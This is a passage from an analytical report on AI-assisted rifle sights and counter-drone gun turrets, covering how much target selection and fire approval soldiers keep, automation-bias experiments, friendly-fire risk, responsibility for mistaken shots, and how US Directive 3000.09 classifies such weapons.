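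The army also leaves some attacks out of the public record. In August a drone launched against troops caused no casualties or damage, and the Israeli regional commander ordered that the launch go unreported, according to Yehoshua (2026), in *צה"ל הסתיר* ("The IDF concealed"). If the army often leaves out harmless launches, published figures will make the drones look more accurate than they are. Israel National News' *IDF fails to intercept Hezbollah drones over Lebanon* (2026) reports that in October the air force also withheld its failure to intercept two of three reconnaissance drones. Those failures did not involve rifles, but they show that the omitted cases don't all bias the record in the same direction.

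### Drones that soldiers shot down

Soldiers in Lebanon did shoot down drones. In the best-documented case, a soldier in an engineering battalion brought a drone down from about 60 metres with a special fragmenting round, which breaks into several pieces. Lebanon24's *سلاح جديد يدخل المعركة... كيف تتصدى إسرائيل لمسيّرات حزب الله؟* summarises an Israel Hayom report on an Israeli military document about the incident. The drone's warhead came off and its battery and electrical system were badly damaged, although the frame stayed mostly in one piece. According to the document, a partial hit was enough to neutralise the drone.

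The summary doesn't specify which sight the soldier used. It describes the "dagger" sight separately, as a tool for interceptions at medium and long range. Fragmenting rounds and the sight could complement each other, because the rounds allow for some aiming error and the sight reduces it. A soldier could use both at once if the sight's ballistic settings suited the ammunition.

Training probably contributed to that success too. The soldier was the only one in his team allowed to use the ammunition, and the document credits both his training and the availability of the cartridge. The Jerusalem Post claims that SMASH turns even untrained reservists into sharpshooters. The computer may well make up for poor marksmanship, but a reservist would still need training to recognise the sound of a drone and to reach for the right magazine in two seconds.

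Other incidents are harder to interpret. Israel National News' *Hezbollah launches explosive drones at IDF troops, Israel strikes back* (2026) reports that the army downed one of two drones aimed at soldiers in early September, but does not explain how. A few days later, troops shot down another drone without injuries, according to Xinhua's *Israeli military says intercepted Hezbollah drone in S. Lebanon* (2026). This was a success for gunfire, but the military's statement did not identify the weapon or the sight.

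Even a long list of such successes would not give a success rate without a count of all the attacks. To learn what the sight added, the army would also need to record whether each shooter had one, when they first noticed the drone, and how many rounds they fired. It could then compare soldiers with and without the sight in similar situations.

The same applies to counts of drones shot down in Ukraine, where soldiers have faced fibre-optic drones for longer. A total that combines kills by machine guns, shotguns and ordinary rifles doesn't measure how much a computerised sight helps. Conditions also differ between the two wars. Mallo and colleagues note that Russia used the drones to cut supply lines well behind the front, while Hezbollah used them to hunt troops close to the border. A driver on a supply road and a sentry in a fixed position have very different chances of hearing a drone in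 time to shoot at it.

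## What does the soldier still decide?

With a shot-timing sight, the soldier still decides what to shoot at and whether to shoot, and the computer picks the moment. The sight doesn't help identify the object, which is the hardest part of the decision. In experiments, people have sometimes given up a correct answer because a machine gave a different one. But the experiment most similar to using a rifle sight that puts a box around a possible target found no clear sign that the box made soldiers shoot the wrong people.

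### Who performs each step

| Step | Ordinary rifle | Aiming aid | Shot-timing sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, with some help from the box |
| Identify | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| Select | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, sometimes from the sight's suggestion |
| Aim | Soldier | Sight calculates, soldier points the rifle | Sight calculates, soldier points the rifle |
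| Time the shot | Soldier | Soldier | Sight, while the soldier holds the trigger |
| Fire | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, once the sight frees the trigger |

The sight changes the timing of the shot most, but it can also influence which target the soldier chooses. Thompson, who runs Smart Shooter's US business, told Schogol that the user identifies the target either alone or with guidance from the detection system. A soldier in a hurry may accept the sight's suggestion.

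Egozi reports that Sharone Aloni, Smart Shooter's head of research and development, says the company's AI automatically prioritises and engages the most critical threat at the moment of firing. Software that ranks threats does part of the target selection. But Egozi's article also says that the shooter designates the target, so Aloni may only mean that the sight suggests the most dangerous one first.

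The soldier also keeps some control over timing, because steering the rifle away from the target prevents the shot.

### The held trigger as consent

With an ordinary rifle, a soldier decides to fire and the shot follows in a fraction of a second. With a shot-timing sight, the soldier agrees in advance to a shot that the computer will time. At Fort Sill, the delay between the soldier's agreement and the shot can last from a few seconds to two minutes.

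The soldier can withdraw consent to fire by releasing the trigger. It works rather like the dead man's handle on a train, which the driver has to keep holding for the train to move. This gives the soldier more control than a launch button would, because the soldier may be unable to stop a launch after pressing the button.

The drawback is that a soldier who gets distracted while holding the trigger of a SMASH rifle still fires as soon as the rifle lines up with the target, whereas a soldier with an ordinary rifle who hesitates or gets distracted doesn't fire.

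The computer only ever blocks shots, but that doesn't show that it can't cause one the soldier didn't want, because soldiers squeeze the trigger at different moments with the two rifles. A soldier with an ordinary rifle waits until the aim looks right and then squeezes, while a soldier with SMASH squeezes first and then waits for the sight to allow the shot. The sight can therefore allow a shot when the soldier with the ordinary rifle would not yet have squeezed, or would have decided not to.

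Suppose someone runs towards the line of fire at 4 metres per second, and the soldier needs half a second to notice and let go of the trigger. The runner covers 2 metres in that time, so the soldier can stop the shot if the runner comes into view more than 2 metres from the line. If someone appears from behind a wall 1 metre from the line, the soldier will let go too late, though an ordinary rifle would be nearly as dangerous if the soldier had just decided to fire.

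The background can change too, because the soldier has to follow the target. To track a drone crossing 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the soldier must turn the rifle by about 23 degrees each second. After a two-second wait, the rifle may point at a friendly position that was well outside the soldier's view when they began to squeeze the trigger.

The soldier has even less time when a friendly drone approaches the line of fire. At 20 metres per second, the drone covers 10 metres in half a second, so the soldier has almost no chance of reacting before it crosses. The tracker may also switch from the chosen target to the drone, which the soldier never agreed to shoot.

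The shooter's consent matters most when a hostage is close to the target. As far as public descriptions show, the computer checks only that the weapon is aligned with the target, so the shooter has to watch the hostage while holding the trigger and be ready to let go. Smart Shooter reassures a shooter who "commits and pulls the trigger" about the timing of the shot, which encourages the shooter to leave the final judgement to the computer.

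### A box is not an identification

Tracking software can follow an object accurately without identifying who owns it. Even recognising a drone's exact model may not show which side it belongs to, because opposing armies often fly the same commercial models. The soldier has to rely on other information, such as where the drone came from, what it is doing and whether anyone nearby has announced a friendly flight.

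Identifying people is harder, because two people carrying the same rifle can look alike through a sight even if one is an enemy fighter and the other a local policeman. An enemy fighter who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but a tracker will still follow him just as well.

Descriptions of the product often blur the distinction between finding a target and identifying it as an enemy. Futurism, reporting what a Smart Shooter employee told another outlet, writes that the AI "scans for and identifies targets". In ordinary speech, "identifies" can simply mean "finds", but a soldier who takes it literally might think that a box marks an enemy.

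Software designed to recognise enemies would have its own problems. *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems* (Tweedell, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory presentation, calls current AI for small arms "brittle and narrowly-defined". Its example is aided target recognition, software that finds and labels possible targets for a person to judge. This software can fail in situations it was not trained for, or when an enemy changes appearance or tactics, which enemies have every reason to do.

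### "Automatically, not autonomously"

Lappin reported that Smart Shooter describes SMASH as working automatically, not autonomously. That description is mostly fair. On a natural reading, an automatic device carries out a fixed task after a person has chosen the target, while an autonomous one chooses the target itself. SMASH is automatic in this sense because the soldier locks the target and holds the trigger. The description would not fit a sight that ranked threats and locked onto one without the soldier's approval, but the public accounts of the rifle sights don't describe that.

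The slogan doesn't show how well the soldier chooses, though. A soldier who locks onto every object with a box around it is technically in control of each shot but adds very little judgement. Whether the sight makes bystanders safer therefore depends on both how many bullets go astray and how often soldiers pick the wrong target.

### Fewer stray bullets, more accurate mistakes

Defense Update presents the sight's "smart trigger" as a way to make soldiers more accurate while avoiding friendly fire and harm to non-combatants. Egozi, in an article on the Australian evaluation, also claims that the sight reduces the risk to friendly forces and civilians.

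The hit model supports the claim about stray bullets. Against a small drone 100 metres away, a soldier with an aiming error of 3 milliradians needs on average about eight rounds per hit, and one with an error of 1 milliradian needs about one and a half. Nearly all of these bullets land somewhere, including many of those that hit, because a rifle bullet can pass through a plastic drone. Firing one or two rounds over a town instead of eight is a real gain in safety.

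But better accuracy makes a wrong choice of target more destructive. Suppose soldiers fire one shot at each of 100 drones, and five of the drones are friendly. The soldiers will probably hit one friendly drone or none at a 12% hit rate, and three or four at 68%. To keep friendly losses as low as before, they would have to cut their mistaken choices from 5% of shots to below 1%.

They would also hit far more enemy drones, so the number of friendly drones lost for each enemy drone destroyed would stay the same. That ratio may be acceptable for drones, but much less so when the targets are people. A first shot that misses a friendly soldier at least gives him a chance to shout or take cover.

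People raised a similar worry about an aiming aid before the current drone sights. *Army's New Sighting System Could Lead Reckless Shooting and Fratricide, Experts Say* (2020) describes a thermal sight that sends its aiming mark to a soldier's night-vision goggles, so the soldier can shoot around corners. Some critics feared it would reduce soldiers' proficiency and cause more friendly-fire casualties. This prediction about a different device is weak evidence against SMASH, but it shows that the problem doesn't depend on AI or on who times the shot.

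### Do soldiers shoot what the machine marks?

The box raises a concern about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to doubt. A soldier who is short of time may treat a bright box around a shape as a reason to fire.

The closest test is *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), by researchers from the US Army, Tufts University and the engineering company Draper. Forty active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded a checkpoint. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them among civilians, and they had to shoot him or let him pass depending on the pattern he wore. The researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns so that some uniforms were easy to identify and others almost impossible.

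Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the figure, 24 with a soft glow and 24 with no marking. In the marked trials, the simulated software also highlighted about a third of the civilians by mistake. The soldiers misjudged 31% of friendly figures and 15% of enemies, and the box had no clear effect on these errors. The clarity of the uniform pattern had a much larger effect, with an error rate of 6.6% when the pattern was clear and 50%, no better than guessing, when it was most heavily blended. With the box, soldiers let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres instead of 27.7.

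This is moderately reassuring for a shot-timing sight, because the box surrounded both friends and enemies, as the SMASH box does. But the figure took at least 16 seconds to reach the soldier, who was in no danger and held game controllers instead of a rifle. The soldier also couldn't lock onto a target, and locking on might make a soldier more committed to it. An experiment with 40 people can easily miss a small effect.

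Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes experiments by Canadian defence researchers in which soldiers looked through the sight of a modified rifle and saw yellow boxes around some objects. The researchers biased the system so that it detected friendly forces more readily than enemies. When the researchers told participants about this bias, participants were more likely to identify targets in line with it. That is a sensible use of true information, but it also means that a soldier's beliefs about the sight can affect whom the soldier shoots, so an exaggerated sales claim could do real harm.

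### When the machine gives an opinion

People are much easier to sway when a machine gives them an answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images flash past, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

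When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72% for their first answers to 54% for their final answers in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second.

These effects are large, but they carry over poorly to a rifle. The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers say the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants were also only about 55% confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether the robot had been right in earlier trials. Changing an uncertain answer is reasonable if the adviser is probably better at the task, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They were wrong, but they had little way of finding out. SMASH's box does not indicate whether a target is hostile,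 so it could influence a soldier in the same way only if the soldier mistook it for a sign that the target was hostile.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested the same tendency on a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. They described some advisers to participants as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

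People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was highest among people who knew a little about AI, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time when an AI advised them, while those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time.

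A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The average person also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice. The figures suggest that training and skill matter, but they don't measure how often a trained soldier would follow a faulty machine.

A later study comes closer to that rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

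Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate the danger of bad advice. When the study's statistical model was restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Training may explain part of the gap. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for civilians, but the gap remained after the model adjusted for this.

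Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful, so it is weak evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The study counts people as following advice only if they switch their answer, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from people who didn't switch because they already had the right answer.

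None of this tested the other half of automation bias, the failure to act because the machine gave no alert. A soldier with a shot-timing sight might ignore a drone because the sight hasn't drawn a box around it. That mistake could be as deadly as shooting at the wrong drone, and it is more likely if soldiers come to rely on the box to find drones.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame both accidents on failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy. They also blame the people and the organisation, because the established practice was to use the automated settings by default.

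The first cause applies poorly to a rifle. Patriot operators worked from symbols on a screen, and the system had classified the aircraft as threats. A soldier with SMASH normally sees the drone itself, and the sight doesn't classify it as hostile.

That could change if armies connect the sights to other equipment. Egozi reports that the SMASH 3000 can join wider networks of sensors and battle-management systems. If a radar operator or a computer labels a track as hostile and sends it to the sight, the soldier receives an identification already made, much as the Patriot crews did. Few soldiers could check it in the three or four seconds they have to act.

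The second cause could occur with any sight. A unit that orders its soldiers to shoot every drone the sight marks creates a similar default, even if each soldier still pulls the trigger.

Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So instead of being told to ignore their equipment, soldiers need to know what it is good at, which for a shot-timing sight is aiming.

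### Who is responsible for a wrong shot?

A soldier who locks the wrong target is the obvious person to blame, and using the sight is no excuse, because it never indicated that the target was hostile. How much blame the soldier deserves should depend on what they could have known. Someone who shoots at a clearly marked friendly vehicle has far less excuse than someone who hears a drone at night, has three seconds to act and was never told that a neighbouring unit was flying drones.

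In that second case, most of the responsibility belongs to the commander who failed to pass on the information. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a US Army study of infantry friendly fire, describes mistaken identification as the last in a series of errors that includes earlier failures of communication, navigation and fire discipline. An inquiry that looks only at the soldier who fired will miss those earlier failures.

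Commanders are also responsible for the rules they set. If procedures require personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the bad results to decisions higher up the organisation rather than to the operator's bias. The same applies to training, since a soldier who has only practised on ranges where every drone is a target has never practised holding fire.

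The maker's responsibility is clearest when the equipment does something the soldier neither chose nor had time to prevent, such as switching to a second drone and firing at it. The army shares the blame if it knew about the fault, or if it issued the sight without testing for it. Blame for a lost zero is harder to assign, because the cause could be a weak mount, poor maintenance or a soldier who skipped a check.

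Makers should also answer for what they lead soldiers to expect. The phrase "automatically, not autonomously" implies that the soldier makes the decision and is therefore responsible for it. But the claim that the rifle fires only when a hit is effectively guaranteed encourages the soldier to rely on the computer. A company that advertises its sight as hitting the target and nothing else can't fairly put all the blame on a soldier who believed it.

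It may be difficult to establish which of these things went wrong. A soldier who fired at a friendly drone may not be sure whether they locked onto it or the tracker jumped to it. An army could settle many such cases by requiring sights to save their video and the times of the lock, the trigger pull and the shot. Without those records, investigators may have little to go on except the soldier's memory of a brief, frightening event.

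## What changes when the gun aims itself?

Once motors aim the gun, a person only has to decide whether it should fire. A programmer can probably remove that step, or reduce it to a veto, without changing the hardware. Most public accounts of today's gun stations describe a person approving each shot, though one maker advertises that its gun could work without approval, and for several other guns it is unclear who approves. Approval takes a few seconds, which a crew can usually spare against one drone but often can't against three. Spotting the drones earlier can make up for that delay.

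### From waiting to steering

A soldier with a shot-timing sight still has to aim the rifle, and may wait too long for a shot. Motors that aim the gun remove most of this wait. The computer measures the gap between where the barrel points and where it should point, the motors close the gap, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

This improves the person's consent in one respect, because less can change between the decision and the shot. But a soldier with SMASH has to keep looking along the rifle, while the operator of a gun station may be sitting in a vehicle and sees only what the cameras show. The gun also stays on the target even if the operator's attention drifts.

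### A rifle that corrects its own aim

ZeroMark's Apex clamps onto an ordinary infantry rifle. According to YesPress' *ZeroMark, Inc*, a promotional company profile, cameras and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) track a drone, and a motorised buttstock adjusts the rifle's aim. YesPress' *Joel Anderson*, a profile of the founder, gives the correction as a few degrees and the range as 200 yards (183 metres). Anderson compares the shooter's task to hitting a 60-foot circle. At 200 yards, that allows an error of just under 3 degrees in any direction, which is consistent with the stated correction.

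A drone crossing at 20 metres per second needs a lead of about 1.4 degrees. That is within the motors' three-degree range, so a soldier could point straight at the drone and let the motors add the lead. At 54 metres per second, the lead is nearly 4 degrees, and the soldier would have to add some of it.

The correction also means the bullet doesn't go exactly where the soldier pointed. At 100 metres, a 3-degree correction shifts the shot about 5 metres to one side or the other, so a soldier who wants to be sure that nobody is behind the drone has to check a strip 10 metres wide.

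The soldier still finds the drone, chooses it and apparently pulls the trigger. US Marines have fired a rifle with the device in Hawaii, and according to the founder's profile, unnamed special units abroad have also used it. Anderson says he wants to build a lifesaving tool and adds, "I don't want police to have AI weapons." That concerns whom he will sell to, and a later owner of the company could decide differently.

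### Who approves fire on a gun station?

Smart Shooter's Hopper appears to leave the operator the same decisions as the company's rifle sights. The operator locks a target on the tablet and gives the command to fire. Israel has ordered the Hopper in small numbers, and the Israeli military has also put one of the company's remote stations at a checkpoint in Hebron.

Accounts conflict on how much control the operator has over Bullfrog, Allen Control Systems' machine-gun mount. Mathews (2025) describes software that identifies and aims at drones "so a human can shoot them". Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls it fully autonomous with a human on the loop, which would normally mean that the operator can stop a shot but doesn't have to approve it. Eric B, in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, lists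 autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but says an operator authorises every engagement. If so, "autonomous" there can only mean that the gun searches and aims without help.

Futurism's *Computer Vision Murder* repeats a remark to Wired by the company's chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, who called the system "fully autonomous-capable" and said the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs. Futurism adds that people still have to approve fire. The company therefore advertises the ability to fire without approval, but none of these accounts reports a customer using it.

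According to Defense and Munitions, the company also claims that Bullfrog "autonomously identified and neutralized" seven drones in its 2025 Army demonstration. It is unclear from that wording whether soldiers approved the shots. More than 40 soldiers qualified on the system in under 30 minutes each. That is very little time to learn when to withhold approval, though it may be enough to learn the controls.

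In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose Bullfrog for L-MADIS, a pair of light vehicles that defend mainly by jamming, under a $6.2 million prototype agreement. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Army and Navy already use the gun, though some of that use may be trials. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* describes a $1.5 million Army contract to fit the gun to vehicles for testing. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have ordered an undisclosed number. UNN's *American engineers integrated the autonomous Bullfrog turret onto the Ukrainian Magura V7* describes a version on a naval drone, where the operator gives only the final command to fire. The gun's targets aren't limited to drones, as the headline of TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) indicates.

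Edda, from the Texas company 9 Mothers, is a 12-gauge shotgun on a 23 kg turret. 9 Mothers' *Edda / AI POINT DEFENSE* describes microphones that give a drone's rough direction and a camera that then tracks it precisely. The turret turns 5 degrees in under 15 milliseconds. At that rate, it would turn halfway round in about half a second. Buyers can add a radar that updates the positions of up to 50 targets every 56 milliseconds, according to RECOIL's *A Tale of Two Techs*.

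The US Army tried the Edda turret at Fort Bragg on 18 August 2026, on a self-driving pickup truck meant to help clear minefields, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* reported in September that the Pentagon was testing the turret against several drones at once. The maker's chief executive mentioned "a large number" of tests but couldn't disclose the results.

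Defense Daily's *Army Begins Assessing Counter-Drone Technology To Aid Countermine Efforts* calls Edda semi-autonomous, while Shephard calls it autonomous. It is unclear who, if anyone, approves its shots. Nobody sits in the truck, so any approval has to come over a data link.

Ukraine's government has been clearer about one of its turrets. The turret detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the engagement with one button, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026) dates the announcement to 9 May and credits the K-2 Brigade with the first combat use.

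The advertising for Sky Sentinel, another Ukrainian turret, goes further. C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine unveils AI turret to counter relentless drone strikes* describes it as detecting, tracking and engaging drones autonomously, and cites a government fundraising platform's claim that no soldier needs to aim it. Someone may still have to approve the shot. By October 2026, more than a dozen AI-driven turrets stood near Kyiv to stop jet-powered attack drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

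Mantis, the newest of these weapons, is a shotgun that a team of young US airmen designed as a cheap last defence for a single location. Military Times' *Airmen design AI-powered shotgun for last-ditch drone defense* (2026) calls it AI-powered. C4ISRNET's *Lifesaving and drone-killing tech from the Air Force Research Laboratory* (2026) calls it autonomous and lists it as still in development. Neither label shows whether a person has to approve the shot.

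| System | Who detects? | Who selects? | Who approves fire? | Can it fire without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroMark Apex | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier | Not advertised |
| SMASH Hopper | Operator, with help from software | Operator | Operator | Not advertised |
| Bullfrog | Software | Software proposes, operator accepts | Operator, in most accounts | Advertised as possible |
| Edda | Software | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
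| Ukrainian one-button turret | Software | Software proposes, operator accepts | Operator | Not advertised |
| Sky Sentinel | Software | Software, according to its advertising | Unclear | Implied by its advertising |
| Mantis | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The third column shows the biggest change from the rifle sights. A soldier with SMASH looks for a drone and locks onto it, whereas an operator with a single button approves or rejects a target that software has already picked, and never considers targets the software missed.

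### One gun, three settings

In simplified form, a gun station's program fires the gun when the barrel points at the place where bullet and drone will meet and the operator has pressed the fire button. If a programmer changes the second condition to "the operator has not pressed stop within two seconds", the operator has only a veto. If the programmer deletes that condition altogether, the gun fires without any operator input. All three versions use the same motors, cameras and trigger.

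The settings differ most when the operator does nothing. If the gun needs approval to fire, a distracted operator lets a drone through, but if the operator can only veto a shot, the gun fires, perhaps at a friendly drone.

If only software makes a gun require human approval before firing, an army could buy the gun and later remove that step with an update. A photograph of the gun wouldn't show whether the step had been removed. An engineer can make the change harder by wiring a physical switch into the firing circuit, so that no software can fire the gun until someone closes the switch.

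### Ten seconds for one drone

A drone flying at 30 metres per second, first seen 300 metres away, arrives in 10 seconds. The times below are assumed for a gun station whose operator approves each shot.

| Step | Assumed time | Drone's distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the computer establishes a steady track | 1.5 s | 255 m |
| Identification: the operator decides whose drone it is | 3 s | 165 m |
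| Approval: the operator presses the button | 1 s | 135 m |
| Aiming: the motors bring the gun to bear | 0.5 s | 120 m |

The steps take six seconds and leave four for shooting. Bullfrog's M240 version fires 850 rounds per minute, so it can fire more than 50 rounds in that time. Against one drone at this speed, there is time to wait for approval.

The margin disappears if the drone is faster. Logan Harris, whose company makes Edda's radar, told RECOIL that FPV drones fly at 70 to 120 mph (about 31 to 54 metres per second). At the top speed, the drone covers 300 metres in 5.6 seconds and arrives before the gun fires.

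### Three drones at once

Suppose three drones arrive together from different directions. The computer can track them all at once, but one operator has to judge them in turn. Assume that the gun takes half a second to aim at each drone and, optimistically, that a one-second burst always brings one down.

| Approval | Drones first seen at | First burst starts at | Second burst | Third burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
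| Each drone separately | 300 m | 120 m | 0 m | Never |
| All three together | 300 m | 120 m | 75 m | 30 m |
| None, software identifies them in 0.5 s | 300 m | 225 m | 180 m | 135 m |
| Each drone separately | 600 m | 420 m | 300 m | 180 m |

If the operator approves each drone separately, the gun stops one of the three. It is aimed at the second just as that drone arrives. If the operator approves the whole group after a single three-second look, the gun stops the second drone in time, but its burst at the third ends just as that drone hits. A gun that needs no approval stops the third drone about 100 metres away.

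In the last row, the operator still approves each shot, but the warning distance is doubled. The operator approves firing at the third drone when it is still almost 200 metres away, so the gun is ready for it sooner than the gun without approval in the row above. Some of these bursts start too far away to be likely to hit. If the gun holds its fire until the drones are within 150 metres, the bursts in the last two rows start at the same distances (150, 105 and 60 metres), so in this example 300 metres of extra warning helps as much as removing the operator's approval.

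Extra warning isn't always available, because buildings or trees can hide a drone until it is close. 9 Mothers designed Edda for such places, with a range of 10 to 100 metres. A drone at 30 metres per second covers 100 metres in 3.3 seconds, which is too little time for the steps above, so a person can approve fire only before the drone appears. Adding operators would help with several drones, but it wouldn't give any operator more time to judge the first one.

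### Should the gun wait for a person?

Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the military argument for autonomy as speed, scale and survivability. The calculation above covers the first two. Survivability depends partly on the radio link. If an uncrewed truck's turret needs human approval to fire, an enemy who jams the link leaves the truck defenceless. This argument is weaker for a gun beside its crew, because a cable can carry the approval.

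Another argument for removing approval is that an operator with one second per drone mostly confirms what the software has already concluded, so approval takes time and adds little judgement. This is a fair criticism of hurried approval, but it is an equally good argument for buying better sensors, which would give the operator time to think.

The first argument against letting the gun fire without an operator's approval is that it may shoot at friendly drones. If 200 of them cross its field of fire every day and the software mistakes 1% for enemies, the gun will shoot at two friendly drones a day. An operator who knows the flight schedule could prevent most of those shots, but the software has only the drone's appearance and path to go on unless someone gives it the schedule. An army might accept the loss of two cheap drones if the gun also saves a crew, but it could not accept the same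 error rate for helicopters.

A person may also notice what is behind the drone. A rifle-calibre machine gun fires about 14 bullets a second, and those that miss can fly more than 3 kilometres. Warships use programmed no-fire sectors to keep their guns from hitting their own masts. On land, such sectors protect a village or a neighbouring position, but not a patrol that has moved since they were programmed. Shotgun pellets fall to the ground within a few hundred metres, so a shotgun turret is much better suited to firing on its own than a machine gun is.

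Small Wars Journal also objects that autonomous weapons without a data link may leave no operator log or video to show whether an attack was lawful. This applies mainly to attack drones, which destroy themselves. A gun station normally survives the engagement and can store recordings if the buyer requires it.

The case for removing human approval is strongest where drones appear at close range and no friendly aircraft or people are within reach of the bullets. A truck in a minefield comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike an airbase.

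### Approving a zone or a period

An operator can also approve fire in advance, within limits. They might allow the gun to shoot at small flying objects that approach faster than 15 metres per second, within 100 metres and in one quarter of the sky, for the next ten minutes. The gun then reacts as fast as one that needs no approval, but a person has decided where, when and at what kind of object it may fire.

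Attack drones already use approval by zone. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target using a map that a person had drawn.

The value of such an approval depends on how tight its limits are. In Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer confirms that about two years earlier ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, though the whole account rests on the manufacturer's word. Someone had approved the mission and its general area, but the order didn't distinguish soldiers from medics or farmers.

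A full circle with a radius of 1,500 metres has 225 times the area of one with a radius of 100 metres, and a day is 144 times as long as ten minutes. If friendly aircraft are spread evenly, approving the larger circle for a day therefore exposes them to the gun for 32,400 times as much total flying time as approving the smaller one for ten minutes. The person approving the small zone can look around and check that it is clear, but nobody can do that for a whole airbase and a whole day, so the larger approval relies mostly on trust in the software.

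Conditions can also change after the approval. If a medical helicopter flies in low, the operator has to cancel the order quickly, which is impossible if the enemy has jammed the link. A short approval that expires unless the operator renews it limits this danger, because a gun that loses contact stops firing within minutes. But the enemy can then disarm the gun by jamming the link until the approval expires.

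## Which of these weapons are autonomous under United States policy?

Under United States policy, a rifle with an aiming aid or a shot-timing sight is not an autonomous weapon, because the soldier selects the target. A turret that fires unless its operator stops it is autonomous, and so is one that fires with nobody watching. A turret that needs approval for each shot is semi-autonomous, but its classification is less clear if it also has a mode for firing without approval. The policy dates from January 2023. President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, but no published update had been found by early December.

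### Who selects the target?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which let the operator step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected.

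Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can automate finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking targets already selected, and "timing of when to fire". The last of these describes a shot-timing sight almost exactly. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets.

An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or three drones coming over a ridge, but a general class of target doesn't count as a group. If the operator tells a gun to shoot any small object flying faster than 15 metres per second, the gun picks its own targets and is therefore autonomous, even if the instruction covers a small zone for only ten minutes.

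The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. A crude gun that shoots at anything that moves is autonomous, while a sight with the best machine learning available is semi-autonomous if the soldier picks the target.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the term flexible because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

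The standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The research service reads it as requiring broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who switches on a turret at a particular base for a particular hour has exercised some judgement in this sense, even if the gun then fires by itself.

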